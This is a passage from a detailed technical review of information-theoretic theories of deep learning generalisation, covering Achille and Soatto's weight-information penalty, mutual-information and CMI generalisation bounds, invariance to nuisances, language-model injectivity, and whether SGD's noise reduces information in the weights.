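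The idea goes back to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, who proposed in 1993 to keep networks simple by limiting the information in their weights. A sender could transmit the training labels to someone who already has the images by sending the weights, followed by the corrections needed to the network's predictions. Achille and colleagues explain that at β = 1, the penalised loss is the length of this message. If the labels follow a rule, the message gets shorter, because the weights add a fixed length but shorten the correction for every label. If the labels are random, any length removed from the corrections has to be added to the weights. According to Achille and Soatto, Hinton and van Camp had no efficient algorithm for minimising this length.

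### A cost for each weight

I(W;D) is the average divergence between q(W|D), the distribution of weights that training produces from one dataset, and q(W), the average of q(W|D) over all possible datasets. Nobody can compute q(W) for a real network, so Achille and Soatto use a fixed distribution p(W), the prior, instead. The average divergence between q(W|D) and p(W) equals I(W;D) plus the divergence between q(W) and p(W), so it is an upper bound on I(W;D) that is tighter when the prior is closer to q(W).

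Two modelling choices turn this bound into a simple formula. During training, each weight is a learned value multiplied by random noise with an average of 1. The logarithm of the noise has a Gaussian distribution with variance α, so a larger α makes the weight less precise. The prior is log-uniform, so a weight's size is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. This is the only prior that stays the same when all weights are rescaled, and Achille and Soatto say that it closely matches the weights of trained networks.

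On a logarithmic scale, the divergence compares a Gaussian of variance α with a flat distribution. It equals a constant minus the Gaussian's entropy, and that entropy is ½ ln α plus another constant. Adding up all the weights gives

I(W;D) ≤ −½ Σ ln α + C.

At α = 0.01, the noise is about 10% of the weight. At α = 1, it is about 131%, so the weight is mostly noise. The more precise weight holds 2.30 nats more information, the same amount as a label drawn uniformly from ten classes. Under the penalty, training makes each weight only as precise as the loss requires. A solution whose weights tolerate a lot of noise is a flat minimum, and the theory later uses this connection to bring in SGD.

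The constant C can be any number, because a flat distribution over an infinitely long scale cannot add up to 1, and Achille and Soatto leave it out. This doesn't affect training, because a constant has no gradient, or comparisons between networks of the same size, because C cancels. But it means that −½ Σ ln α is not an absolute amount of information, and it is negative if every α is above 1.

Limiting the prior to a finite range would give C a definite value. If weights can range in size from 10⁻⁸ to 1, ignoring their signs, C is about 1.5 nats per weight. Achille and Soatto's main experiment used a small version of AlexNet, an image network, with about 1.4 million weights, so C would be about 2 million nats, compared with 115,000 nats for the random labels. They admit that their prior makes the resulting bound on test error vacuous, and point out that Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel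 Roy had obtained a non-vacuous bound with Gaussian distributions.

In their 2019 paper, Achille and colleagues define the information in the weights for one trained network and one dataset. They choose a reference distribution before seeing the data, then find the distribution of weights that minimises the loss plus β times the divergence from the reference. That divergence is the information in the weights at level β. Its value depends on the reference, and they compare choosing a reference to choosing a unit. They accept that encoding millions of weights usually takes far more nats than encoding the labels, and instead study how the amount changes with β.

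### From information to the generalisation gap

The decomposition shows how memorising lowers the training loss, but it does not bound the error on new data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a bound that does. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, it is

average generalisation gap ≤ √(I(W;D)/2n), with I(W;D) in nats.

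The proof compares two situations:

1. Evaluate the weights on the dataset they came from, and the average is the training loss. Evaluate them on an independent dataset of the same size, and it is the loss on new data. The gap is the difference between these averages.
2. For fixed weights, the average loss over n independent examples varies little from one dataset to another, on a scale of at most 1/(2√n).
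3. If two variables share I nats of information, the average of such a function can differ from its value for independent variables by at most this scale times √(2I). Multiplying the two gives √(I/2n).

With 50,000 examples, 1,000 nats of information in the weights guarantee an average generalisation gap of at most 0.1, and 10,000 nats guarantee a gap of at most 0.32. At 100,000 nats the bound reaches 1, the largest possible gap, so it guarantees nothing. Storing random labels for ten classes takes about 115,000 nats, for which the bound is 1.07.

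The bound also gives the least information that a network with a given gap must contain. Zhang and colleagues' network had a gap of about 0.90 with random labels, which requires at least 81,000 nats if other datasets would give a similar gap. With the true labels the gap was 0.14, which requires only about 2,000 nats. The real amount may be much larger, because a network with high information can also have a small gap. A network can also have a small gap and predict badly. One that ignores its training set has zero information and zero gap, but its predictions are no better than guesses.

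Xu and Raginsky also proposed minimising the training loss plus a penalty on I(W;D), and, like Achille and Soatto, replaced the penalty with a divergence from a fixed distribution. The solution is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights at random, with a higher probability for those with a low training loss. Achille and colleagues consider this algorithm impractical for real deep networks.

Achille and Soatto connect their own penalty to new data through PAC-Bayes theory ("probably approximately correct"), which bounds the error of randomly drawn weights. The version they use comes from David McAllester. For any prior p(W) fixed before seeing the data, and any number λ above ½,

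average test loss ≤ [training loss + λ L_max D(q(W|D)‖p(W))] / [N(1 − 1/(2λ))].

Here N is the number of examples, the training loss is the sum over all of them, and L_max is the largest possible loss on one example. Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is the penalised loss with β = λL_max, so one can derive the same objective without the information bottleneck. With the best prior, q(W), the average divergence is exactly I(W;D).

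If the training loss is zero and L_max = 1, the best choice of λ is 1, and the bound is twice the divergence divided by N. For 1,000 nats and 50,000 examples this is 0.04, lower than the 0.1 from Xu and Raginsky's formula. But it becomes vacuous at a smaller divergence than theirs, 25,000 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory (2024)* calls bounds that shrink like I/n fast-rate bounds and those that shrink like √(I/n) slow-rate bounds.

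### Random labels and the critical β

Memorising one random label lowers the cross-entropy by 2.30 nats but adds at least 2.30 nats to I(W;D), which the penalised loss multiplies by β. Memorising should therefore lower the penalised loss when β is below 1 but not when it is above 1, regardless of the number of examples or the design of the network.

Achille and Soatto tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. They trained the small AlexNet for 360 epochs with their penalty and without weight decay, using large batches of 500 to keep the noise from SGD low. For datasets of various sizes, the network changed sharply near β = 1 from memorising the labels to failing to fit them. They then trained three different networks on 10,000 images, with β between 0.01 and 100. All three stopped memorising slightly before β reached 1.

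They also measured how much information memorising takes. They fixed β at 0.1, low enough for the network to overfit, and randomised a growing share of the labels of 30,000 images. The information in the weights rose with the share of random labels. For completely random labels the increase was about 3 nats per image, compared with the 2.30 nats in a label. The unknown constant C cancels because this is an increase. The excess may also explain why the networks stopped memorising early. If storing a label takes 3 nats, memorising it lowers the loss only when β is below about 0.77.

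True labels behave differently because one rule covers many images. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 nats to store. With 10,000 images it reduces cross-entropy by up to 23,000 nats, so learning it lowers the total loss until β reaches about 23. Achille and Soatto did find a wide range of β above 1 in which the network fitted true labels without much overfitting. The information needed to fit true labels levelled off as they added images, whereas for random labels it grew in proportion to the number of images.

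In another experiment, they trained All-CNN, a network made only of convolutional layers, on true labels with different numbers of filters. As the number of weights grew, the test error levelled off instead of rising. They then kept the size fixed and varied β, and the test error followed a U-shape. It was high when the weights could hold very little information, fell as they held more, and rose again when β was so low that the network overfitted. Textbooks predict this U-shape as a model's complexity increases, but increasing the number of weights did not produce it.

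These results make I(W;D) a better measure of complexity than the number of weights, but the U-shaped curve of test error against β comes from one network on one dataset. Any strong penalty would be likely to raise test error, so the rise at large β is less informative than the rise at small β. Both experiments also control the information through an explicit penalty. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so a separate argument has to show that it keeps the information low.

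### Bounds since 2020

The noise on the weights keeps Achille and Soatto's quantity finite, but ordinary training ends with exact weights. I(W;D) can then be infinite even for a very simple procedure, such as averaging a set of continuous numbers. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) solved this problem in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* by using a different measure. Their setup has n pairs of examples, and a coin flip for each pair decides which example goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the trained weights reveal about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. Each pair contributes at most one bit, so for 50,000 pairs CMI is at most about 34,700 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is at most √(2 CMI/n).

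Suppose a learning algorithm outputs 100 of its 50,000 training examples and nothing else. If the examples are continuous, I(W;D) is infinite. CMI is 100 bits, or 69 nats, which gives a bound of about 0.05 on the generalisation gap.

CMI does not help with deterministic training. With a fixed random seed, different training sets usually give slightly different weights, and someone who knows the procedure can tell from them which examples it used. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, therefore measure how much the network's losses on the two examples in each pair reveal about which one was used for training. By the data processing inequality, the losses reveal no more than the weights do. They calculated bounds for a convolutional network distinguishing handwritten 4s from 9s, and for the larger ResNet-50, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.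 The bounds were numerically accurate in several cases, including some with randomised labels, whereas bounds based on the weights tend to grow as training continues. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) reduces the information further by using only the difference between the two losses.

*Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the exact average error on new data when the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The formula uses the training error and the information that the loss on a single example carries about whether the network trained on that example. But this information depends only on the training error and the error on new data, so measuring it amounts to measuring the error on new data, and the formula doesn't explain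 why that error is low.

Information can also be high when the gap is tiny. Suppose a network's loss is always 0.500 on the training example in each pair and 0.501 on the other. The gap is 0.001, but the losses reveal which example in every pair was used for training, so the information is at its maximum and the bound is above 1. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proved that something like this is unavoidable in a class of convex problems with at least about as many dimensions as examples. For every sufficiently accurate learner in these problems, there is a data distribution on which the loss differences alone reveal a number of bits proportional to n, although the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Scaling the bound by the typical size of the loss differences gives the right order of magnitude, but so does that size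 without the information term.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, avoid similar counterexamples by projecting the weights onto a few random directions, rounding the result, and measuring the information in this compressed copy. Their bound adds the difference between the copy's generalisation gap and the original's, and it shrinks like 1/√n for the counterexamples. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, because every learner that memorises has a counterpart that doesn't memorise and has a comparable gap. This is compatible with Yueksel's theorem, which concerns accurate learners, because a learner can have a small gap without being accurate.

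The measures based on pairs need extra examples, and I(W;D) is very hard to estimate for large networks. Yang and colleagues used Hinton and van Camp's idea of a message to define a quantity that they can compute from training data alone. They divide the training set into blocks, train on the blocks so far, and measure the loss on the labels of the next block. They add up these losses and subtract the final network's loss on the whole training set. The remainder is large if the earlier labels did not help to predict the later ones. For 50,000 random labels it would be about 115,000 nats, the same as the overfitting term in Achille and Soatto's decomposition. Yang and colleagues proved that, when the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, the average remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the remainder's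 correlation with the generalisation gap was above 0.9.

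## Does low information in the weights force a low I(X;T)?

A popular summary of Achille and Soatto's theory is that training keeps the information in the weights low, and that the network therefore learns to ignore irrelevant detail in its inputs. That inference depends on a theorem about how the weights limit the activations. In his *CS 103* lecture slides (2019), Achille calls this theorem the Emergence Bound and presents it as showing that minimal weights lead to minimal activations, and hence to invariance.

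The argument first links the information in the weights to I(X;T), then links I(X;T) to nuisances. The second step is simpler and applies to any representation, whether or not the network adds noise.

### From minimality to invariance

Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient representation T satisfies I(T;n) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y), assuming that the nuisance n is independent of the label Y and affects T only through the input X.

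1. The label and the nuisance both reach T only through X, so by the data processing inequality I(T;Y,n) ≤ I(X;T).
2. The left-hand side equals I(T;n) + I(T;Y|n), where I(T;Y|n) is what T reveals about the label to someone who already knows the nuisance.
3. Since n and Y are independent, I(T;Y|n) is at least I(T;Y), which equals I(X;Y) because T is sufficient. Subtracting it gives the bound.

The bound can fail if T is not sufficient for Y. For the eight binary strings, I(X;Y) is 1 bit, and a T that keeps only the last two digits has I(X;T) = 2 bits. The bound would limit T to 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the nuisance, but T holds 2 bits.

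To show that invariance also requires minimality, Achille and Soatto construct a nuisance that, together with the label, determines the input. In the example, this nuisance is the last two digits. The inequality in step 1 then becomes an equality, and the information about this nuisance falls short of the bound by at most H(Y|X). If the input determines the label, the shortfall is zero, and a sufficient representation is invariant exactly when it is minimal. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, the shortfall is at most about 0.01 bits. If 11% of the labels in a two-class task were flipped at random, it could reach 0.5 bits, and the equivalence would be only approximate.

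I(X;T) cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the limit on nuisance information cannot rise either, as long as the later layers remain sufficient. Achille and Soatto therefore expect stacking layers to promote invariance. But the proposition does not guarantee that I(X;T) is small in the first place.

### One noisy layer

The theorem about the weights starts with a layer that computes T = WX, without an activation function. The weights have the same multiplicative noise as in the formula for I(W;D), where α is the variance of the noise's logarithm.

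Consider one unit whose inputs are uncorrelated and average zero. Its output varies from input to input, and this variation is the signal. The noise adds a variance that is e^α − 1 times as large as the signal's. Noise therefore accounts for a share (e^α − 1)/e^α = 1 − e^(−α) of the total. If the output is roughly Gaussian, the information that it carries about the input is −½ ln of that share:

g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)).

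Doubling a weight also doubles its noise, so g does not depend on the size of the weights. The rescaling that Saxe and colleagues used to criticise earlier measurements therefore leaves g unchanged.

For a layer with d units, the theorem states that

g(α) ≤ [I(X;T) + TC(T)]/d ≤ g(α) + c,

where c is at most 1 and shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs. TC is the total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution of the units and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Achille and Soatto use it to measure disentanglement, meaning that different units capture separate aspects of the input. Since TC is never negative, the upper limit applies to I(X;T) alone as well.

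| α | Noise relative to the weight | g(α), nats per unit | Limit for 100 units, ignoring c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131% | 0.23 | 23 nats |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1.18 | 118 nats |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.31 | 231 nats |

Noisier weights thus lower the limit on information about the input, as the theory requires, but the limits in the table are far from minimal. Lowering the limit for 100 units to the 2.3 nats in a ten-class label would require g = 0.023, which means noise about 4.6 times as large as the weights.

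The paper calls g an increasing function of α, but g falls as α grows. It also sets α = exp(−I/m), where I is the information in the layer's m weights, but its cost formula, −½ Σ ln α, implies α = exp(−2I/m). At 1 nat per weight, the first formula gives α = 0.37 and g = 0.59 nats, and the second gives α = 0.14 and g = 1.03 nats. With either formula, when the weights contain less information, there is more noise and the limit on I(X;T) is lower.

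### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the inputs to the layer to be uncorrelated. If 100 inputs are copies of one number and all the weights are equal, the copies of the signal add up, while the independent noise on the weights partly averages out. The signal's variance relative to the noise is 100 times larger than with uncorrelated inputs, and at α = 1 the unit carries about 2 nats instead of 0.23. This exceeds the theorem's maximum of 1.23. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and so are many units in a hidden layer.

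The outputs must also be approximately Gaussian. This is reasonable when each unit sums many inputs of similar importance, and less so when a few inputs dominate.

The lower limit also requires the layer's inputs to average zero. If the inputs hardly vary around a large average, the layer has little information to transmit, however precise its weights are. ReLU activations are never negative, so their average is usually above zero. The paper's proof derives only the upper limit, but the popular summary needs only that limit.

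The most important assumption is that the network draws new noise for every input and that whoever reads the activations doesn't know the noise values. If the network draws the noise once and keeps it, W is an ordinary fixed matrix, and one can almost always recover the input exactly when W has at least as many outputs as inputs.

The theorem also uses the cost formula, an upper bound on I(W;D), rather than I(W;D) itself, and this bound can be large when I(W;D) is zero. For example, the weights of an untrained, randomly initialised network contain no information about any dataset, so I(W;D) is zero. But the weights have exact values, so α is zero and g is infinite. Low information in the weights limits I(X;T) only when the information is low because of noise on the weights.

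### Many layers

In a deep network, the last layer cannot hold more than the tightest earlier restriction allows:

I(X;T_L) ≤ min d_k [g(α_k) + 1],

where the minimum runs over the layers k before layer L, and d_k is the number of units in layer k. The activation functions do not matter, because applying a function to a layer cannot add information. With layers of 1,000, 100 and 10 units and α = 1 throughout, the three limits are about 1,230, 123 and 12.3 nats, so the bound is 12.3.

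Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this bound need not be tight. One reason is that it depends only on the tightest layer and doesn't account for information already lost before that layer or removed by the others.

The formula also adds 1 nat to g for each unit, however noisy the weights are. If every layer has at least 12 units, the bound is above 12 nats. Distinguishing all 60,000 MNIST training images takes ln 60,000, or about 11 nats. So for a network of ordinary width, the many-layer bound cannot rule out that the last layer identifies every training image.

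### Occluded digits

Achille and Soatto also tested the prediction directly. They placed small squares at random positions over MNIST digits, making the pattern of squares a nuisance. They then trained digit classifiers with their penalty on the information in the weights, using several values of β, and estimated how much information each classifier's representation contained about the squares.

To estimate I(T;n), they trained another network, a discriminator, to judge whether a representation and a pattern of squares belong together. If the discriminator is perfect, its odds that the two match equal the probability of the representation given the pattern, divided by the representation's overall probability. I(T;n) is the average log of these odds over matching pairs, so a pair with odds of 3 to 1 contributes ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. If the discriminator can only guess, the odds are 1 to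 1 and the estimate is zero.

As the penalty reduced the information in the weights, the estimated information about the squares fell, while the classifiers kept the information about the digit. The estimates stayed below the theoretical bound and followed a similar trend.

This is the best direct evidence for the link, but it is limited to networks with noisy weights. The experiment cannot distinguish a classifier that has learned to ignore the squares from one whose noise blurs them. Achille and Soatto also warn that the estimate has no guarantees, since it will be too low if the discriminator misses a faint trace of the squares. The experiment used one small dataset with artificial clutter, which is very different from the lighting and position changes in real photographs.

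### Networks without noise

In ordinary networks, whose weights are fixed after training, the exact I(X;T) is usually infinite or constant at its maximum. A similar result now exists for language models.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer never gives two different prompts the same activations at the last token. Most language models use this design.

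1. The activations are a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, provided that the activation function is smooth too, like tanh or GELU.
2. For any two prompts, the distance between their activations is therefore either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, which rules out the former.
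3. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into such a set, so this remains true after any finite number of steps, with full batches or with SGD.

In practice, the distances between different prompts' activations are small but far above rounding error. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from 100,000 taken from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other text. No two prompts had the same activations in any layer they checked. Their threshold for a collision was a distance below 0.000001, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

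They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at all token positions in one layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves to the next. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's activations.

If the 100,000 prompts are equally likely, H(X) is 16.6 bits, and so is I(X;T) at the last token. Training doesn't change this value, whatever the procedure. An untrained model has I(W;D) = 0 and still has the largest possible I(X;T), so for these networks, strictly speaking, low information in the weights does not force a low I(X;T).

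*i-RevNet* (2018) presents a convolutional network that classifies images well even though all its layers before a final projection are invertible and so lose no information about the image. Each of these layers is a sufficient representation, but as far from minimal as possible.

### Effective information

Achille and colleagues concede this point in their 2019 paper. They note that networks trained for classification keep enough information in the last layer to reconstruct the image, far more than they need to predict the label. They therefore replace I(X;T) with the information the network uses.

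Their definition relies on the Fisher information of the weights, F, a matrix that measures how sharply the network's predictions change when its weights change. If F is large in some direction, even a small change to the weights in that direction alters the predictions. The effective information is calculated as follows:

1. Add imaginary Gaussian noise with covariance βF⁻¹ to the trained weights. Weights that matter a great deal get little noise, and weights that hardly matter get a lot.
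2. Compute the layer's activations with the perturbed weights, and call them T′.
3. The effective information is I(X;T′), the information about the input that survives the perturbation.

The reasoning is that the perturbed networks all make nearly the same predictions, so the network cannot be relying on any detail of the input that such a perturbation removes from the activations. A specially trained decoder might still find that detail in the unperturbed activations.

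This noise adapts to the network, unlike bins of a fixed width. When one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate, F changes so that the noise in the activations grows in proportion, which leaves the effective information unchanged. But the effective information still depends on β, which the researcher chooses.

To connect effective information to the weights, Achille and colleagues use the Fisher information of the activations about the input. For small β, they give it as

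F(T|X) = (1/β) ∇ₓf · J F Jᵗ · ∇ₓf,

where J describes how the activations change with the weights, and ∇ₓf how they change with the input. The effective information is then approximately

H(X) − ½ E ln[(2πe)^k / |F(T|X)|],

where k is the number of input components, E is the average over inputs and |·| is the determinant. A flatter minimum has a smaller F, which makes F(T|X) smaller and lowers the effective information. Reducing F a hundredfold in every direction lowers it by ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats, for each input component.

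The paper's formula for F(T|X) is not quite right. Noise with covariance βF⁻¹ on the weights produces noise with covariance βJF⁻¹Jᵗ on the activations, and the formula should use the inverse of this second matrix. The paper instead uses JFJᵗ/β, which is generally different. For a single unit T = wx with x = 2, the correct result is F/(4β), but the paper's formula gives 4F/β. Both are proportional to F, so the conclusion that a flatter minimum lowers the effective information still holds.

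The approximations impose more serious limits. The formula for effective information assumes that the activations nearly identify the input. If a layer has fewer units than the input has components, the determinant of F(T|X) is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. The formula therefore describes layers that keep almost all the information about the input, whereas a minimal representation keeps very little. The derivation also assumes a small perturbation, but the noise grows without limit as F approaches zero.

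A low I(W;D) does not guarantee a low F either. Training might end at nearly the same weights whatever the dataset, which would make I(W;D) small even if the minimum is sharp. In a toy problem in the same paper, a model with redundant parameters estimates the mean of 100 numbers. The information between weights and data was about 4 nats, while the measure based on the curvature of the loss gave 4,000 to 5,000. The 2019 result therefore gives a reason to expect flat minima to lower effective information, under approximations that are questionable for narrow layers. It does not establish that networks with a low I(W;D) have a low I(X;T).

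*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) tests what information can be extracted from a network's activations by training a small neural network as a decoder. On simple decision tasks inspired by neuroscience and on image classification, networks first encoded meaningful information that was irrelevant to the task, and the decoder could extract less of it later in training. This resembles the compression phase reported in 2017. But the irrelevant information may have changed into a form that a small decoder cannot read, and the result gives little evidence about whether low information in the weights caused the drop.

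### Flatness and sensitivity

Flat minima also constrain the activations of noiseless networks in a way that doesn't involve mutual information. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) builds on work by Ma and Ying that compares how the output responds to changes in the weights and to changes in the input.

The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a change to either affects the rest of the network through the same product. With a single weight w and input x, the output's sensitivity to x is w/x times its sensitivity to w. For a whole weight matrix W, the sensitivity to the input is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the sensitivity to the weights. If a network trained on squared error fits its data almost perfectly, the sharpness of the minimum equals the average squared sensitivity to the weights. A flat minimum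 therefore limits how strongly the output can react to small changes in the input, as long as the weights are not too large.

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima and lower sensitivity. They also tracked how much the network shrinks a small volume of inputs around each image. With batches of 32, this volume kept shrinking after the sharpness had stopped falling, so flatness cannot be the only cause of the shrinkage.

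Chen and colleagues state that their bounds do not guarantee compression, because a flatter minimum with larger weights can have a looser bound. Low sensitivity also differs from low information, because shrinking all the outputs lowers the sensitivity but removes no information. A network can respond very little to small changes around each training image and still give each image distinct activations.

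## Does stochastic gradient descent reduce this information?

Ordinary training does not include Achille and Soatto's penalty on I(W;D), and they acknowledge that this seems to undermine the theory. They argue that SGD has a similar effect because its noise steers training towards flat minima, where the loss hardly changes when the weights do, and because a network in a flat minimum needs little information in its weights.

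### Why a flat minimum needs few bits

The idea that one can store the weights of a flat minimum at low precision goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. Suppose the loss rises by ½hδ² when a weight is off by δ, where h is the curvature of the loss. If a rise of 0.005 is acceptable, a weight with curvature 1 can be off by 0.1, but a weight with curvature 100 by only 0.01. Storing the more sensitive weight takes one more decimal digit, which is 3.3 bits or 2.3 nats.

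Achille and Soatto made this precise with their multiplicative noise. More noise on a weight makes it cheaper to store but raises the loss. At the best compromise, a weight of size w costs ½ ln(2hw²/β) nats, apart from the unknown constant C. Adding up the costs of K weights gives

I(W;D) ≤ (K/2) ln[2‖w‖²‖H‖/(K²β)] + C,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖H‖ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For weights of the same size, a hundredfold lower curvature reduces the bound by 2.3 nats per weight. (The published formula has an extra factor K in one term, which looks like a misprint, because adding up the costs does not produce it.)

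The bound applies to a copy of the weights with this noise added. SGD does not add this noise to the final weights, so the proposition does not show that the exact weights contain little information about the training set.

### The free-energy view

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, tried to show that SGD itself limits information. They treat SGD as a continuous random process. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights never come to rest, but the probability of finding them in any region settles into a steady distribution. Chaudhari and Soatto proved, under some assumptions, that this distribution minimises

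average potential − τ × entropy of the weights.

Here τ = η/(2B), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and B is the number of examples in a batch. The potential is a function of the weights, related to the loss but not necessarily equal to it. Physicists call such an expression a free energy and τ a temperature. The first term keeps the weights where the potential is low, and the second spreads them out. With η = 0.1, cutting the batch size from 128 to 32 raises τ from about 0.0004 to 0.0016.

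The more SGD scatters the weights around their best values, the less information they contain about the training set. Suppose a weight's best value varies between datasets with variance 1, and SGD scatters the weight around that value with variance τ/h, where τ is the noise level and h is the curvature of the loss. The weight then contains ½ ln(1 + h/τ) nats of information about the training set. With h = 1, this is 2.3 nats at τ = 0.01 and 1.2 nats at τ = 0.1. Lowering h to 0.1 while keeping τ at 0.01 also gives 1.2 nats, so noisier training and flatter minima have the same effect here.

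The free energy has the same form as Achille and Soatto's penalised loss, with τ in place of β and a uniform prior over the weights. Chaudhari and Soatto therefore state that SGD contains an information bottleneck. This bottleneck concerns the weights, and the free energy has no term for I(X;T).

The weak point is the potential, which Chaudhari and Soatto define as −τ times the logarithm of the steady distribution. Any distribution minimises a free energy whose potential is defined from it in this way, so the theorem has few implications for generalisation unless the potential is close to the training loss. They proved that the two are equal only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions. They measured the noise in small image networks and found it confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the directions. Random movement cannot spread the weights in a direction that has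 almost no noise, even if the loss is flat there.

Chaudhari and Soatto's experiments also conflict with the 2017 diffusion picture, in which the weights wander at random late in training. They trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and recorded its weights after each epoch. Unlike a random walk, the path had slow periodic components, and weights from distant epochs were correlated. The average gradient also stayed large, falling only about threefold. They conclude that SGD tends to move in loops instead of settling around a minimum.

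Real training is also much shorter than this. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that most networks train for only a few epochs, although they cite results suggesting that SGD reaches its steady distribution quickly with small batches or high learning rates. Engineers also often reduce the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which takes τ towards zero. Any effect of the entropy term on the final weights would then have to come from earlier in training.

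*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) develops the analogy with physics by hypothesising that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises the expected training loss minus temperature times entropy, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) proves a version of this for networks whose predictions stay the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. In this version, weight decay acts like pressure, and half the squared length of the weight vector acts like volume. At a fixed learning rate, the temperature is proportional to the square root of the weight decay. The temperature formula uses a single noise variance for all directions, so it does not capture the uneven noise that Chaudhari and Soatto measured.

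### Escaping from sharp minima

In 2019 Achille and colleagues gave a different argument, based on how long SGD stays in a minimum before the noise carries it out. They adapted a law from physics about particles that escape from a well through thermal motion. In their version, the expected escape time is proportional to

exp([𝓕(saddle) − 𝓕(minimum)]/τ), with 𝓕 = loss + (τ/2) ln|F|.

The saddle is the lowest pass out of the minimum. |F|, the determinant of the Fisher information of the weights, is larger at sharper minima. The temperature τ is again proportional to η/B. Training therefore behaves as if it minimised 𝓕 instead of the loss.

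Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss 0.01 lower than a flat one, but its |F| is 100 times larger. The larger |F| adds (τ/2) ln 100, or about 2.3τ, to its free energy 𝓕. At τ = 0.001 this is 0.0023, so the sharp minimum still has the lower free energy. At τ = 0.01 it is 0.023, so the flat minimum has the lower free energy. If the two losses are equal, the flat minimum has the lower free energy at any positive temperature.

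Achille and colleagues admit that the law "does not apply to SGD, whose noise is highly anisotropic". But they say that Zeke Xie and colleagues extended it to anisotropic noise in 2020, and that their own argument needs only the tendency towards flatter minima at higher temperatures, not the exact escape times.

A simple calculation supports this reply but also shows a weakness in it. Let a weight have curvature h and noise of variance s, so that SGD scatters it with variance τs/h and raises the average loss by τs/2. If the noise is isotropic, s is the same everywhere and the rise doesn't depend on sharpness. If the noise is stronger where the curvature is higher, say s = h, the rise is τh/2, which is larger in sharper minima and makes SGD more likely to leave them. But the weight's variance is then τ whatever the curvature, so a flat minimum no longer spreads the weights more than a sharp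 one. The preference for flat minima therefore does not by itself make the weights less informative about the data.

The formula has another problem in ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights into and out of a unit so that the changes cancel leaves every prediction the same. F is therefore zero in that direction, so its determinant is zero and ln|F| is minus infinity at every minimum. Adding a small constant to F avoids this, as does the Gaussian prior in another of their formulas, but the result then depends on the constant.

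### What smaller batches did

Achille and colleagues tested the prediction on the toy problem mentioned earlier, with 100 numbers in each dataset and a model with one parameter, w. The numbers came from a Gaussian whose mean was chosen at random between −1 and 1. The model estimated the mean as φ(w), where the fixed function φ takes the same value at several points and is steeper near zero. Each dataset therefore had several equally good solutions, some sharper than others.

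With smaller batches, SGD ended up further from the sharp region near zero, and both the Fisher information and the estimate of I(W;D) fell. They were highest with a batch of 100, where SGD becomes gradient descent without noise. The Fisher-based measure was far too large to indicate the amount of information, but it followed the same trend as the estimate of I(W;D).

However, the estimate of I(W;D) depended on the Fisher information F. To get a finite value, Achille and colleagues assumed that the final weight had Gaussian noise with variance 1/F, so a flatter minimum automatically came with more noise. The equally good solutions also all give the same estimate of the mean, so moving to a flatter one lowered the information without improving the prediction. The experiment is therefore not evidence that this kind of reduction helps generalisation.

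They also trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Smaller batches again gave a much lower Fisher information, measured this time by its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Training on fewer of the ten classes also lowered it, as expected if it reflects how much the network has to learn. In a small network that learned to separate points in a plane, however, the Fisher information grew during training as the boundary between the classes became more complex. The claim that SGD reduces information therefore means that SGD with more noise leads to less information than SGD with less noise, not that information falls during training.

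### Can sharp minima generalise?

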